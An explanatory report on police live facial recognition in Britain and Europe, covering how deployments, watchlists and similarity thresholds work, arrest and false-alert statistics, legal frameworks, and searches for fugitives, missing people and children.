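# Live facial recognition in democracies: finding fugitives and missing persons without constant monitoring of the public

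## How police search a crowd for a face

Live facial recognition is a police method for finding particular people in a public place. Officers set up a camera, and software compares the faces of people passing it with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for, who may be suspects, escaped prisoners or missing children. Nearly everyone who passes has nothing to do with the search, but the software has to process their faces too, because it can rule a person out only by making the comparison. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, first tried the method at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and South Wales Police followed in 2017. Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces with it in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology.

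The British government regards live facial recognition as a major advance in catching offenders. Civil liberties groups reply that the police have no business scanning people they do not suspect of anything. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether a democracy can use it to find a murderer or a lost child without ending up watching everybody all the time, and much of the answer depends on what the cameras and the officers do.

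### A deployment from start to finish

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, sets out the procedure in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Officers must have a valid policing reason, be able to show why facial recognition is the right tool, and set out where and when they plan to use it. They then draw up a watchlist for that one operation. The pictures are generally custody photographs, the civil liberties organisation Statewatch reported in *England* (2026). Police may also include people who are not suspects, such as missing or vulnerable people and those who pose a risk to themselves or others, according to a separate Home Office factsheet, also called *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

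Police mount the camera on top of a van or on a lamppost. They have to tell the public about it with signs at the site and usually with social media posts beforehand. POST notes one exception, when a critical threat leaves no time for notice. A fugitive who sees the sign can avoid the camera by taking another street.

Once the camera is running, the software searches the video for regions that have the layout of a face and marks them. It may not get a usable image of a person who looks at the ground or wears a scarf over the mouth, and faces are harder to find in dense crowds.

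The software then converts each face into a biometric template, a string of numbers that represents it. In a typical modern system, the software first scales and rotates the image so that the eyes and mouth sit in a standard position. It then passes the image through a neural network, a program trained on a very large number of photographs instead of built from rules written by a programmer. During training, developers adjust the network until two pictures of the same person produce similar strings and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The string is often a few hundred numbers long, and no single number measures a simple feature such as the width of the nose. The software has already made templates of every picture on the watchlist in the same way.

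The template is biometric data under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. The Act defines such data as personal data from technical processing of a person's characteristics which "allows or confirms the unique identification of that individual", a passage the Home Office quotes in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). An ordinary photograph of a street does not meet this definition just because it shows faces.

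Comparing two faces is now a matter of arithmetic. If *a* is the template of a passer-by and *b* the template of someone on the watchlist, a common measure of similarity is

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The software computes the score by multiplying the two strings of numbers together number by number, adding up the products, and dividing by the magnitude of each string so that only the pattern counts. The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the two patterns are. Police suppliers such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia have their own versions of this calculation, but these also produce a score, which POST describes as running from 0 to 1. The score measures resemblance, not probability, so a score of 0.6 does not mean there is a 60 per cent chance that the two images show the same person.

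Police set a similarity threshold, and the software ignores every score below it. Some live systems use 0.6, according to POST. A lower threshold detects more of the people on the watchlist but also produces more false alerts, which flag someone who is not the person on the watchlist.

Even a small operation requires a lot of computation. McMillan (2026), in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*, a newsletter article about policing in Cambridgeshire, reports that cameras scanned 56,534 faces during two six-hour operations in Peterborough, or more than one per second. The watchlists held 579 and 577 people. If the software compared each face once with each person on the watchlist for that operation, it made about 33 million comparisons. The total counts scanned faces, so someone who passed the cameras twice may appear in it twice.

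When a score clears the threshold, the system sends nearby officers an alert with the video still and the watchlist image. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether they show the same person and whether to approach. The alert alone does not justify an arrest, because the officer needs reasonable grounds to think that the person has committed an offence.

The Home Office relies heavily on this human check to guard against wrongful arrest, but it is less certain how much the check protects people from being stopped. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with a man on the watchlist who turned out to be his brother. According to the High Court judgment on the force's policy, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the officers doubted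 that Thompson was the man they wanted but questioned him anyway. They made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints.

The last step is deletion. Most passers-by trigger no alert, so the system immediately and automatically deletes their templates. It also blurs their faces in the images that officers see. Deletion limits what the police can do with these templates afterwards, but the police have still made them. Police destroy the watchlist after the operation. Images connected with an alert may last longer. Cambridgeshire's police delete them straight after use or within 24 hours, according to McMillan.

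### Two other searches with the same kind of software

Police also use facial recognition in two ways that don't involve scanning passing crowds, and people often cite figures or examples from one kind of use in arguments about another.

Police use retrospective facial recognition to search stored images for a face after an event. An investigator has a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera or a doorbell, and the software compares it with the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The software lists the most similar images. A trained operator looks through them, and if one seems right, an investigating officer makes further checks. Every force in England and Wales does this, and together they run over 25,000 searches a month on the national database.

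The other method is operator-initiated facial recognition, an identity check on one person. An officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name, and a phone app compares the picture with images the police already hold. South Wales Police used it on a 15-year-old whom officers believed to be missing and who refused to say who he was. Gwent Police also use it, and the Metropolitan Police are trying it out. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* cites police documents in which West Yorkshire Police expected to have the app during 2026, though the force said it had set no date.

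In both of these searches, the police have a picture of a face and want to know whose it is. With live recognition, they usually know whom they want and need to find out where that person is. Any passer-by could be that person, so they have to scan everyone. This is why the dispute over constant monitoring centres on live use, although a retrospective search also affects people the police do not suspect, because their pictures are in the database.

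### Where live recognition stands in December 2026

Published counts of the British police forces using live facial recognition differ. On 4 December 2025 the Home Office counted ten in its consultation paper but named thirteen in a factsheet published the same day. POST also counted thirteen, out of the 43 forces in England and Wales, in March 2026. By June, Statewatch's list included Cambridgeshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley, which were not among the thirteen. Together, the lists include sixteen forces that have used live recognition at least once, though some may not use it regularly. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned its first deployment for 25 November in Bath, using equipment from South Wales Police.

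The count excludes British Transport Police, which polices the railways and has announced it will extend its own trial to London Underground stations. Police in Scotland and Northern Ireland use only retrospective search.

The government paid for ten facial recognition vans in 2025 and announced forty more in January 2026, enough for at least one per force in England and Wales. The Metropolitan Police have also tested cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, which staff monitored remotely while officers waited in the streets to make stops.

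There is still no Act of Parliament specifically about live facial recognition. Police rely on their common law powers and on general data protection, human rights and equality legislation. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026), the Home Office promised a specific law, a code of practice and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that failed to comply.

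The rest of Europe has moved more cautiously. Sweden's government set out in 2025 to create a law that would let police use live facial recognition within the limits of EU law. Italy's data protection authority objected in 2021 to the live system police were planning. Parliament then imposed a moratorium on facial recognition cameras in public places and later extended it to the end of 2025. In Germany, whether police may use live recognition depends partly on each state's police law, and Hesse began using it in the district around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025.

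### Three layers of European law

Police in Sweden, Italy and Germany are bound by three bodies of law. The first is the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the 46 states of the Council of Europe, with its own court in Strasbourg. Article 8 protects private life, Article 10 free expression and Article 11 peaceful assembly. A state may interfere with these rights only under rules that have the quality of law, and only so far as is "necessary in a democratic society". The second is European Union law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and, as a separate right, personal data. The main laws that add detail are the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which governs how police handle personal data, and the AI Act of 2024, which prohibits most police use of live facial recognition. The third is national constitutional law, which can protect people more than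 the Convention does. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, has recognised since 1983 that individuals have a right to decide how their own data is used.

Of these, only the Convention binds the United Kingdom. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on it in British courts, and Thompson and his fellow claimant, the campaigner Silkie Carlo, used the Act to challenge the Metropolitan Police. The Charter and the AI Act do not apply to British police because the UK has left the EU, but the Data Protection Act 2018, much of which was written to implement EU rules, remains in force. The UK also has no single written constitution that its judges could use to strike down an Act of Parliament.

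### Four people the police might look for

The software treats everyone on a watchlist alike, and it scans passers-by the same way whoever the police are looking for. Whether one scan is more justified than another therefore depends on the person on the list, the danger, and what the police know about where to look. Four imagined cases show how much these factors can vary.

In the first case, someone abducted a child two hours ago. The parents have supplied a recent photograph, the child is in grave danger, and the area where the abductor could be is still fairly small. That area grows every hour, so a search may be of little use by tomorrow.

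The second case is a convicted murderer on the run. The police have a good custody photograph, and the state is clearly entitled to find him. But he may have been free for months, he could be in any city or abroad, and unlike the child, he is trying not to be found.

The third is an adult who left home by choice and whose family has reported her missing. She has committed no offence. She may be in a desperate state, or she may be getting away from the person who called the police, and officers often cannot tell which when the report comes in. Police could put her on a watchlist under the Home Office's categories, which include missing people and set no condition about whether the person wants to be found.

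In the last case, the police have a valid court warrant for someone accused of shoplifting who missed the hearing. People like this do end up on watchlists. Suffolk Police, for example, used live facial recognition and arrested four people for failing to appear in court. But the offence is minor, and there is seldom any hurry. People wanted for minor offences also far outnumber escaped murderers, so a force that puts them on its watchlists will always have somebody to look for.

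## What it means to find someone: fugitives, suspects and missing persons

A real watchlist mixes these four cases with several others. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of deployments from January to mid-October, shows that the Metropolitan Police (the Met) put about 15,000 to 19,000 people on each list. According to Biometric Update's *More missing children than transparency in UK police live facial recognition watchlists*, the College of Policing, the professional body for UK police, accepts listing people who are wanted by the police or a court, are missing, or are victims of crime.

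### Who the police are looking for

Searching for a convicted fugitive is the easiest case to justify. A court has found him guilty and sentenced him, and nobody can carry out the sentence until the police find him. How much other people should give up to help find him still depends on his crime and on the danger he poses now.

People wanted by a court may not be guilty of anything. Many have missed a hearing, and the case can stall without them. The charge may be as serious as rape or as minor as shoplifting. In London, live facial recognition led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The courts wanted 549 of those people, the largest group, and the Met itself wanted 347, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even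 amid legal challenge*.

The people police seek for their own investigations are mostly suspects. Officers want to question them, sometimes urgently, before they destroy evidence or hurt someone else. The police may be wrong about a suspect, and often no court has yet reviewed their reasons for seeking him.

People under court orders are different, because the police usually know where they live. Officers put them on the watchlist to stop them in the street and check that they are complying. One man convicted of stalking was banned by court order from using software to hide his browsing history. Cameras in Lewisham picked him out 14 months after his sentence, officers found that he had a private browsing app, and he went to prison for 20 months. Such checks often find nothing wrong. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach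 of their conditions, according to the Metropolitan Police. At the 2026 Carnival they stopped 86 and arrested seven, the Home Office reported. These checks may well be worth making, but they are a form of supervision, and counting them as finding people who were in hiding is misleading.

When police look for a missing person, they are acting for that person's sake. A child's wish to stay away is not decisive, because adults have a duty to keep the child safe, but an adult's wish carries far more weight. Adults in Britain are free to leave home without telling anyone, and when officers find a missing adult safe, they normally tell the family only that the person is safe, unless he or she agrees to share more. This partly protects the woman in the third imagined case if she is fleeing the person who reported her, but she may not have wanted anyone to look for her at all. If she is suicidal,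 most people would think a search justified even against her wishes. A sensible rule would put her on the list for a short time and require someone to review the decision as officers learn more about her.

Victims are the hardest group to describe, because a victim may also be missing, a witness, or a suspect in another case. An alert can also lead police to question the alleged victim of a crime instead of the suspect. According to Holgate and Farbey, the Met stopped and questioned Shaun Thompson near London Bridge while looking for his brother, who was on the watchlist and on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

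### Arrests and the number of faces behind them

The Met's log lists the location, watchlist size, alerts, their outcomes and an estimate of the faces scanned for each deployment. From 6 January to 16 October 2026, it recorded almost 300 deployments, with about 4.6 million faces scanned, 2,900 alerts and 1,500 arrests.

Statewatch reported a much lower figure of 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026. That figure is wrong, probably because someone dropped a digit. The log reaches 1.7 million faces on 17 April, and by then the force had made 444 arrests from 917 alerts.

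The Croydon figures support the same conclusion. The fixed cameras there led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The log has 89 Croydon arrests for January to March, which leaves 84 for October to December. Adding the 19 arrests from the first two January deployments gives 103, the number in Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026), published on 19 January.

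Results vary considerably from place to place. In Westminster, which includes the West End, police scanned more than a million faces in 34 deployments during 2025, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that police spent £320,000 on a railway trial in London and made no arrests directly from it.

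| Where and when | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2026 | about 293,000 | 129 | about 2,300 | Metropolitan Police |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 | Metropolitan Police |
| All London deployments by the Met, January to October 2026 | about 4.6 million | about 1,500 | about 3,100 | Metropolitan Police |
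| All London deployments by the Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 | Metropolitan Police |
| Westminster, 2025 | over 1 million | 147 | about 6,800 | Biometric Update |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | about 18,800 | Statewatch |
| London rail trial, reported September 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | none made | Liang |

The rail result is surprising given the Met's results near stations. At King's Cross on 15 April, the Met scanned 26,343 faces and made seven arrests, so crowds at stations include people the police want. The railway police may have been using a shorter or different watchlist. That could also explain why an arrest in Essex took six times as many scans as in London.

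Critics and police also measure yield differently. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, calculated that only 0.04 per cent of the faces scanned in 2024 led to an arrest, Computer Weekly reported. The Met prefer to cite the Croydon cameras, which produced an arrest every 35 minutes. Garbett's figure reflects how many passers-by are scanned for each arrest, while the Met's reflects how quickly arrests are made. The Met's figure counts only the time the cameras were on, not the hours of all the officers who stood in the street waiting for alerts.

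Arrest counts also don't show how many people were convicted. By September 2025 the Met had made more than 1,400 arrests with live facial recognition since the start of 2024, and police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of those people. In Croydon, police had charged or cautioned 193 of the 249 people arrested by January 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*. But charges are a poor measure of success for people wanted by a court, because many of them had already been charged.

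About half of the alerts end without an arrest. Of the 917 alerts up to 17 April, the Met recorded 359 as leading to no action and 106 as leading to some other outcome. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that most of the people flagged the previous year were not wanted for arrest. Some of the alerts without an arrest must come from checks on people under court orders, since an offender who is obeying the order is free to go.

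Surrey Police's *Surrey register of deployments* shows the pattern more clearly because it lists arrests that came from an alert separately from other arrests at the scene. In Woking on 7 April 2026, police scanned 22,122 faces and had four alerts. They checked two people under court orders and arranged a voluntary interview with a third person about a theft. The only arrest that day did not come from an alert. In Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), the entry for the city centre on 12 December 2025 lists 40,766 faces scanned, 15 alerts, one arrest and 12 other outcomes.

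### Looking for somebody, or for anybody

The Met's log also classifies each deployment by purpose. About 280 went to what the force calls crime hotspots, and 15 covered events such as football matches and the Carnival. Two other categories would fit the search for a particular person much better: deployments in response to specific intelligence about where a wanted person is, and the "missing person hotspot". The Met recorded no deployments under either between January and mid-October.

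On 8 January, the watchlist in Harlesden, in north-west London, had 16,846 people on it and the one in Hammersmith had 16,844. For most other pairs of deployments on the same day, the lists are nearly as close in length. This suggests that much of each list is common to the whole of London, though it does not prove that the names were the same. The Met, however, describe the Croydon watchlists as bespoke and based on intelligence.

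An average deployment produced about ten alerts from a list of about 18,000 people, so about one listed person in 1,800 turned up. That is a good result for a force that would be happy to arrest anyone on the list, but it means a poor chance of finding one particular murderer. The chance improves if police know roughly where he is, but then they are relying on that intelligence as much as on the camera, and they may be able to send officers to look for him in the usual way.

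### How many would the police have found anyway?

When an alert leads to an arrest, the camera has located the person before other police methods did. The police might still have found him without it, and the value of live facial recognition depends on whether they would have.

Some cases strongly support using the cameras. One woman arrested in Croydon had been at large for more than 20 years after failing to appear in court in 2004 for an assault. At the 2025 Carnival, police arrested a man whom the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. Ordinary policing had not found either of them, although quite possibly nobody had been looking for the woman for a long time.

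Other facts about the Croydon arrests suggest that some of the people were not hard to find. Three quarters of those arrested in the first three months lived in Croydon, and officers might have caught some of them by knocking on the door, or when they next came into contact with the police. The Met says live facial recognition is significantly quicker than door-to-door enquiries, but its announcement gives no times to compare. Of the 173 arrests, 37 were for breaches of court-imposed conditions. Police usually had an address for these people too, but might not have discovered the breach without a check.

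Speed matters even when the police would eventually have made the arrest. Catching a rapist seven months sooner may spare someone from being raped, while catching a shoplifter seven months sooner prevents very little harm, and an average across all arrests hides this difference.

The Met could answer much of the question from their own files. For each person arrested, they could publish how long the police had been looking and how many times officers had already tried the person's address. They could also take everyone on one day's watchlist and count how many of those who never passed a camera were arrested by other means over the next six months. The comparison would be imperfect, since people who walk down busy high streets differ from those who stay at home, but it would be much better than a count of arrests.

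### The fall in crime in Croydon

The Met also claim that the Croydon cameras reduced crime. Over the six months of the pilot, crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same period a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. In January the force had reported a 12 per cent fall in crime in Fairfield ward, which includes the town centre.

This is a before-and-after comparison for one place. The announcement gives no figures for a similar town centre without fixed cameras, for the surrounding streets or for London as a whole. If crime fell by a similar amount elsewhere, the cameras may not have caused the drop. If it rose in nearby streets, some offenders may have moved there. The Met also chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and crime in places chosen after a bad spell often falls without any intervention.

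Cameras were also used in the comparison year. Inside Croydon reported that the Met had brought temporary deployments to the borough for two years before the pilot. The Met's totals fit with this, as only 103 of the 249 arrests in Croydon since the start of 2024 came from the pilot. The comparison is therefore between more and less scanning. If the cameras do cut crime, this would make their effect look smaller than it is, but it also makes it harder to say what caused the change.

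The cameras also ran for only a small part of the six months. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests come to about 100 hours of scanning, out of nearly 4,400 hours in the period. The cameras could still have had an effect, most obviously by removing a few people who commit a great many offences. The signs may also have deterred passers-by from offending, since they could not easily tell when the cameras were on. But each operation also brought specialist officers and neighbourhood teams into the town centre, and extra officers may reduce crime with or without cameras. The fall in violence against women and girls is especially hard to interpret, because much of that violence happens indoors and much of it is never reported to the police.

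Because the pilot consisted of 24 separate operations, the Met could have run a better test by choosing the days at random and sending the same number of officers on other days with the cameras off. Failing that, it could compare Croydon month by month with several similar town centres, starting well before October 2025.

The Metropolitan Police said in January that they would evaluate the pilot, and later told Statewatch that an annual report due around October would include information about it. On 19 November 2026 the force's page of facial recognition documents still listed only the 2025 report. Meanwhile, the Home Office repeated the 10.5 per cent figure when it announced the new law, and the Met cited the Croydon results in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, which concerns the West End. The arrests are well documented, but the claim about crime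 is too weak to justify a decision of that size.

### What the figures show about missing people

Politicians and police regularly mention missing people when they explain what live facial recognition is for, but the published results include very little about them. Neither the Met's log nor Greater Manchester's has a column for missing people found. Officers who found a missing woman safe and well would presumably record it under "other" outcomes. In the Met's log, that heading covers everything short of an arrest and accounts for 106 alerts up to 17 April, so the number of missing people among them is probably small and could be zero.

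The Met's policy allows such searches. At a missing person hotspot, every missing person the force is looking for goes on the watchlist. This rule is simple. Officers do not have to guess from a first report who is in danger, and a person missing from one end of London may well turn up at the other. But the rule puts abducted children on the same list as adults who chose to leave, regardless of where any of them are likely to be. If officers had to record why each adult was at risk, and remove anyone who had been in touch to say they were safe, it would take little work and would limit the power to the cases people have in mind when they support it.

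So far, the rule on missing person hotspots matters mostly for what it permits, because the Met recorded no deployments at them in the first nine and a half months of 2026. Missing people may also be on the lists used at crime hotspots, but there they have the same odds of being spotted as everyone else on the list. Live facial recognition can help find a child who has been missing for two hours only if a camera is in the right place that afternoon, such as the bus station the child passes through.

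Some successes that people credit to facial recognition did not come from live scanning of the public. The 15-year-old whom South Wales Police checked with the phone app was already standing in front of an officer. In India, Delhi Police announced in 2018 that facial recognition had identified nearly 3,000 missing children in four days. They had compared photographs of about 45,000 children living in children's homes with pictures of children reported missing. Later that year the Delhi High Court heard that the software's accuracy was only 2 per cent. Searching stored photographs may still be the better method for that problem, since the children were already in care and only their identities were in doubt.

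The case for using live recognition to find missing people therefore rests, for now, on plausibility. It could work well in a few urgent cases where police have a recent photograph and a good idea of the area the person is in. Police could show this by publishing how many missing people it finds, their ages, how long they had been missing, and whether they wanted to be found.

### Children on the lists

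The dispute over missing people sharpened in December 2025, when the rights group Liberty and *The Times* published an investigation into children on watchlists. It found that people under 18, some of them under 12, had appeared on six forces' lists at least 1,600 times. The true figure may be much higher, because some forces, including the Met, could not give full numbers. But the figure is a count of entries, and police draw up a new list for each deployment, so one child who stays missing for months may account for many of them.

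Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, said she was "deeply concerned" and asked why police needed to do this. The MP Siân Berry said it was appalling because children are especially vulnerable to the risks to privacy and safety. Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary replied that some under-18s commit serious crimes and that a large share of high-risk missing people are under 18.

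Ian Acheson, a former prison governor who is now director of community safety at the Home Office, pointed out that minors made up 65 per cent of missing persons in 2023–24. Many of them run away from care homes and are in danger of sexual and criminal exploitation. He also noted that juveniles were involved in 18 per cent of about 53,000 knife offences. A ban on putting children on watchlists would remove whatever chance the cameras offer of finding missing children, who have the strongest claim to be found. But Acheson thinks the safeguards are insufficient and that the police must do more to regulate their use of the cameras on minors.

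The argument is hard to settle because the figures do not separate the children police want to protect from those they want to arrest. In England a child can be held criminally responsible from the age of ten, so even an 11-year-old could be on the list for either reason. The difference matters when an officer stops a child. If the child is a missing girl, the officer needs to know that she may be with the person exploiting her, or may be running away from someone at home. With a 15-year-old suspect, the officer has to consider his rights under arrest and whether the offence was serious enough to put a child on the list.

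The College of Policing already requires forces to "specifically identify and document" the inclusion of minors. Forces interpret this differently, and some record how many children are on a list while others do not. None gives the reasons. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, wants a clear rationale for every person listed, but it warned that data protection should not become a barrier to safeguarding children. Forces could meet both concerns by recording each child as missing, suspected, wanted by a court or a victim, and publishing the totals without names.

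## False alerts and the arithmetic of rare targets

Putting a missing child on a watchlist helps her only if the software recognises her as she passes the camera. It also exposes everyone else who passes to a small risk of being mistaken for her. Police, journalists and campaigners publish figures for that risk that can differ a thousandfold, even when nobody has miscounted, because they divide the number of errors by different totals.

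### Errors per face and errors per alert

Testers measure a live system with two rates:

true positive identification rate = correct alerts ÷ passages by people on the watchlist

false positive identification rate = false alerts ÷ passages by people not on the watchlist

An officer who has just received an alert needs another number, the share of alerts that are false. It depends on both rates and on how many of the passers-by are on the list. If *q* is the proportion of passages by listed people, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

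false share of alerts = (1 − *q*) × *f* / ((1 − *q*) × *f* + *q* × *t*)

When hardly anyone in the crowd is on the list, *q* is tiny, and even a very low *f* can produce more false alerts than correct ones. By June 2026, British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The force's false alert rate per face scanned was about a tenth of the Met's for most of 2024, but 100 per cent of its alerts were false.

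Early trials in London looked bad by the same measure. According to Tony Thompson's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019), University of Essex researchers attended six of the Met's trials and counted only eight correct matches out of 42. The false share of the Met's alerts then fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to the news site South West Londoner. The Met prefers to quote a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent for the year to September 2025, or ten false alerts among more than three million faces (BBC, *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*). Both 2025 figures are right, but one is nearly 2,000 times the other because the first is a share of alerts and the second is a share of faces scanned.

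### What a higher threshold costs

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tests police software on recordings from the summer of 2022, when 401 recruited people walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff among the ordinary crowd, most of them ten times. The watchlist contains about 180,000 custody pictures. The testers add the walkers' photographs to the list to measure correct recognition and remove them to measure false alerts. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) covers tests of the Met's software, made by NEC. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers Essex Police's software, which scores faces on a different scale, up to 100.

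| Similarity threshold (Corsight) | Listed people recognised | False alerts in the test | False alerts per face, list of 18,000 | The same for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 375 |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | none | none |

Moving the threshold from 45 to 60 cuts false alerts by a factor of 24 and loses about seven in every hundred listed people who pass. The loss is harder to see in the street, because a missed person leaves no record. On 19 October 2024, Essex Police's system produced five alerts in Southend, one of them false, with the threshold at 55. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises the force's deployments, reports that staff later replayed the footage at 40 and got four more alerts.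 All four seemed to be correct. If they were, the live system had missed as many listed people as it had found.

In a Cambridge University trial in February 2025, 188 actors walked past live cameras in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist, compared with 89 per cent in a laboratory test of the same software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The laboratory test was easier because its walkers were photographed the same day, the weather was bright, and the organisers told them not to look down at their phones. Police should probably expect a rate closer to half on an ordinary street.

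Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, told Essex Police to keep its threshold between 50 and 55. He advised that lowering it from 55 to 51 would find an extra 1.7 per cent of listed people, which was not necessarily worth the additional false alarms. As a rough check, the force scanned 2.6 million faces in its first 76 deployments and had about 350 correct alerts, so the lower threshold might have found seven more people. At the laboratory's error rates, and with the force's usual list of about 2,000, it would also have produced some 66 more false alerts. Those error rates are probably too pessimistic for Essex, because they predict about 50 false alerts at 55 and the force recorded four. If the extra false alerts were lower in the same proportion, there would be five or six of them for seven more people found, and the decision would be close.

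The Met kept their threshold at 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024. They raised it to 0.62 for two weeks in July and to 0.64 on 25 July 2024, where it has stayed. Holgate and Farbey report one false alert for every 33,435 faces between 1 January and 10 September 2024, mostly at the lower setting, with 2.1 per cent of alerts false. They found no false alerts among the force's 453 alerts in the rest of 2024, and 12 from 1 January to 10 October 2025. The Metropolitan Police also give 12 as the total for the whole of 2025, among more than three million faces, or about one in 250,000. The absence of false alerts in late 2024 was partly luck, since at the 2025 rate one would expect two or three among 453 alerts.

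### One child and a million passers-by

Each comparison between a passing face and a picture on the list is another chance of a mistake. If *p* is the chance that a stranger's face clears the threshold against one listed picture, and the list has *N* pictures, then the chance of a false alert for that stranger is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

which is very nearly *N* × *p* as long as the result is small. A list ten times as long therefore gives about ten times as many false alerts. The chance of recognising someone who is on the list hardly changes.

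In the 2023 test of the Met's software, at a threshold of 0.6, the false positive identification rate was 0.017 per cent (one in 6,000) with a watchlist of 10,000 people and 0.002 per cent (one in 60,000) with a watchlist of 1,000. Dividing either rate by the length of the list gives a chance of about one in 60 million that a single comparison produces a false match.

Suppose police are searching for one missing child, and cameras scan passers-by a million times during the search. With only her picture on the list, the software makes a million comparisons, and the expected number of false alerts is 0.017, or about one for every 60 such operations. If police add 10,000 other people to the list, they should expect 170 false alerts, hardly any of them for the child. Her chance of recognition is the same in both operations. A short list protects passers-by from being stopped in error, but it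 doesn't reduce the number of faces the software has to process.

At the Met's actual rate in most of 2024, a million passages would bring 30 false alerts rather than 170, and at the 2025 rate about four. Part of the gap comes from the Met's higher threshold. The make-up of the Corsight test also matters, because Black and Asian people triggered almost all of its false alerts and made up a large part of both the walkers and the watchlist. Police also count an alert as false only when somebody establishes that it was, and they may never find out whether an alert was right if the person disappears into the crowd.

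The long list will also find other people the police want. In the 2024 figures there was one alert for roughly every 700 faces, so a million passages would have produced some 1,400 correct alerts, none of them for the child. Whether those alerts justify 30 or 170 mistaken ones depends on who the 1,400 people are.

A search can be worthwhile even if a high share of its alerts are false. Police may have only a vague idea where a missing child is, so that there is a one in a hundred chance that she will pass the camera. If hers is the only picture on the list, two out of three alerts would be false. But only about one in 39 such operations would produce an alert, and officers would then have one person to check, which few people would object to.

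These calculations assume a good photograph, which a missing person's family may not have. On 26 August 2025 the Essex system wrongly flagged a passer-by as a high-risk missing child whose photograph was taken from the side. The match scored 75.46, far above the threshold of 55. No false alert in the laboratory's test of that software scored above 61, so a threshold just high enough to prevent every false alert in the test would not have prevented this one. Two of the force's other three false alerts came from tiny, low-resolution pictures on the watchlist, and the force has since set a minimum size for faces.

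For a six-year-old, both the chance of recognition and the chance of a false alert are largely guesswork. The youngest of the laboratory's walkers was 12. Jennings cites a finding by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that accuracy is generally much lower for children under 13, whose faces change quickly. Essex usually leaves children that young off its lists unless the danger is serious, as with a high-risk missing child.

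### A brother on the list

Averages also do not show the kind of mistake that led the Met to stop Shaun Thompson near London Bridge, when the software matched him with his brother. Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols areas affected by youth violence. A court had issued a warrant for the brother, who was accused of seriously injuring Thompson and had breached bail.

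Thompson showed the officers a copy of his passport photograph on his phone. They held him for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents, according to South West Londoner. They let him go after looking up his brother's record on the Police National Computer. Thompson told the BBC the experience was "intimidating" and "aggressive".

The one-in-60-million chance applies to strangers. Brothers often look alike, so Thompson was many times more likely than anyone else in the street to trigger an alert that day, and he would have been just as likely to trigger one the next day. He has said he is scared that it will happen again.

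Relatives also tend to live near each other and use the same shops and stations, and police put cameras where they hope people on the list will pass. If one in ten of the roughly 17,000 people on a typical Met watchlist has a brother or sister in London who looks very like them, about 1,700 innocent people run a risk that the published rates leave out. The laboratory would not have picked this up in its test, because it recruited its walkers through acting agencies and the police cadets, and any of their siblings among the custody pictures would have been there by coincidence.

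Even among strangers, false alerts concentrate on a few people. In the Corsight test, 27 of the 401 walkers caused all 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45. At 55, three people caused all seven, and at 60, one person caused both. Someone who resembles a person on the list can expect to be flagged repeatedly for as long as that person's picture stays on it.

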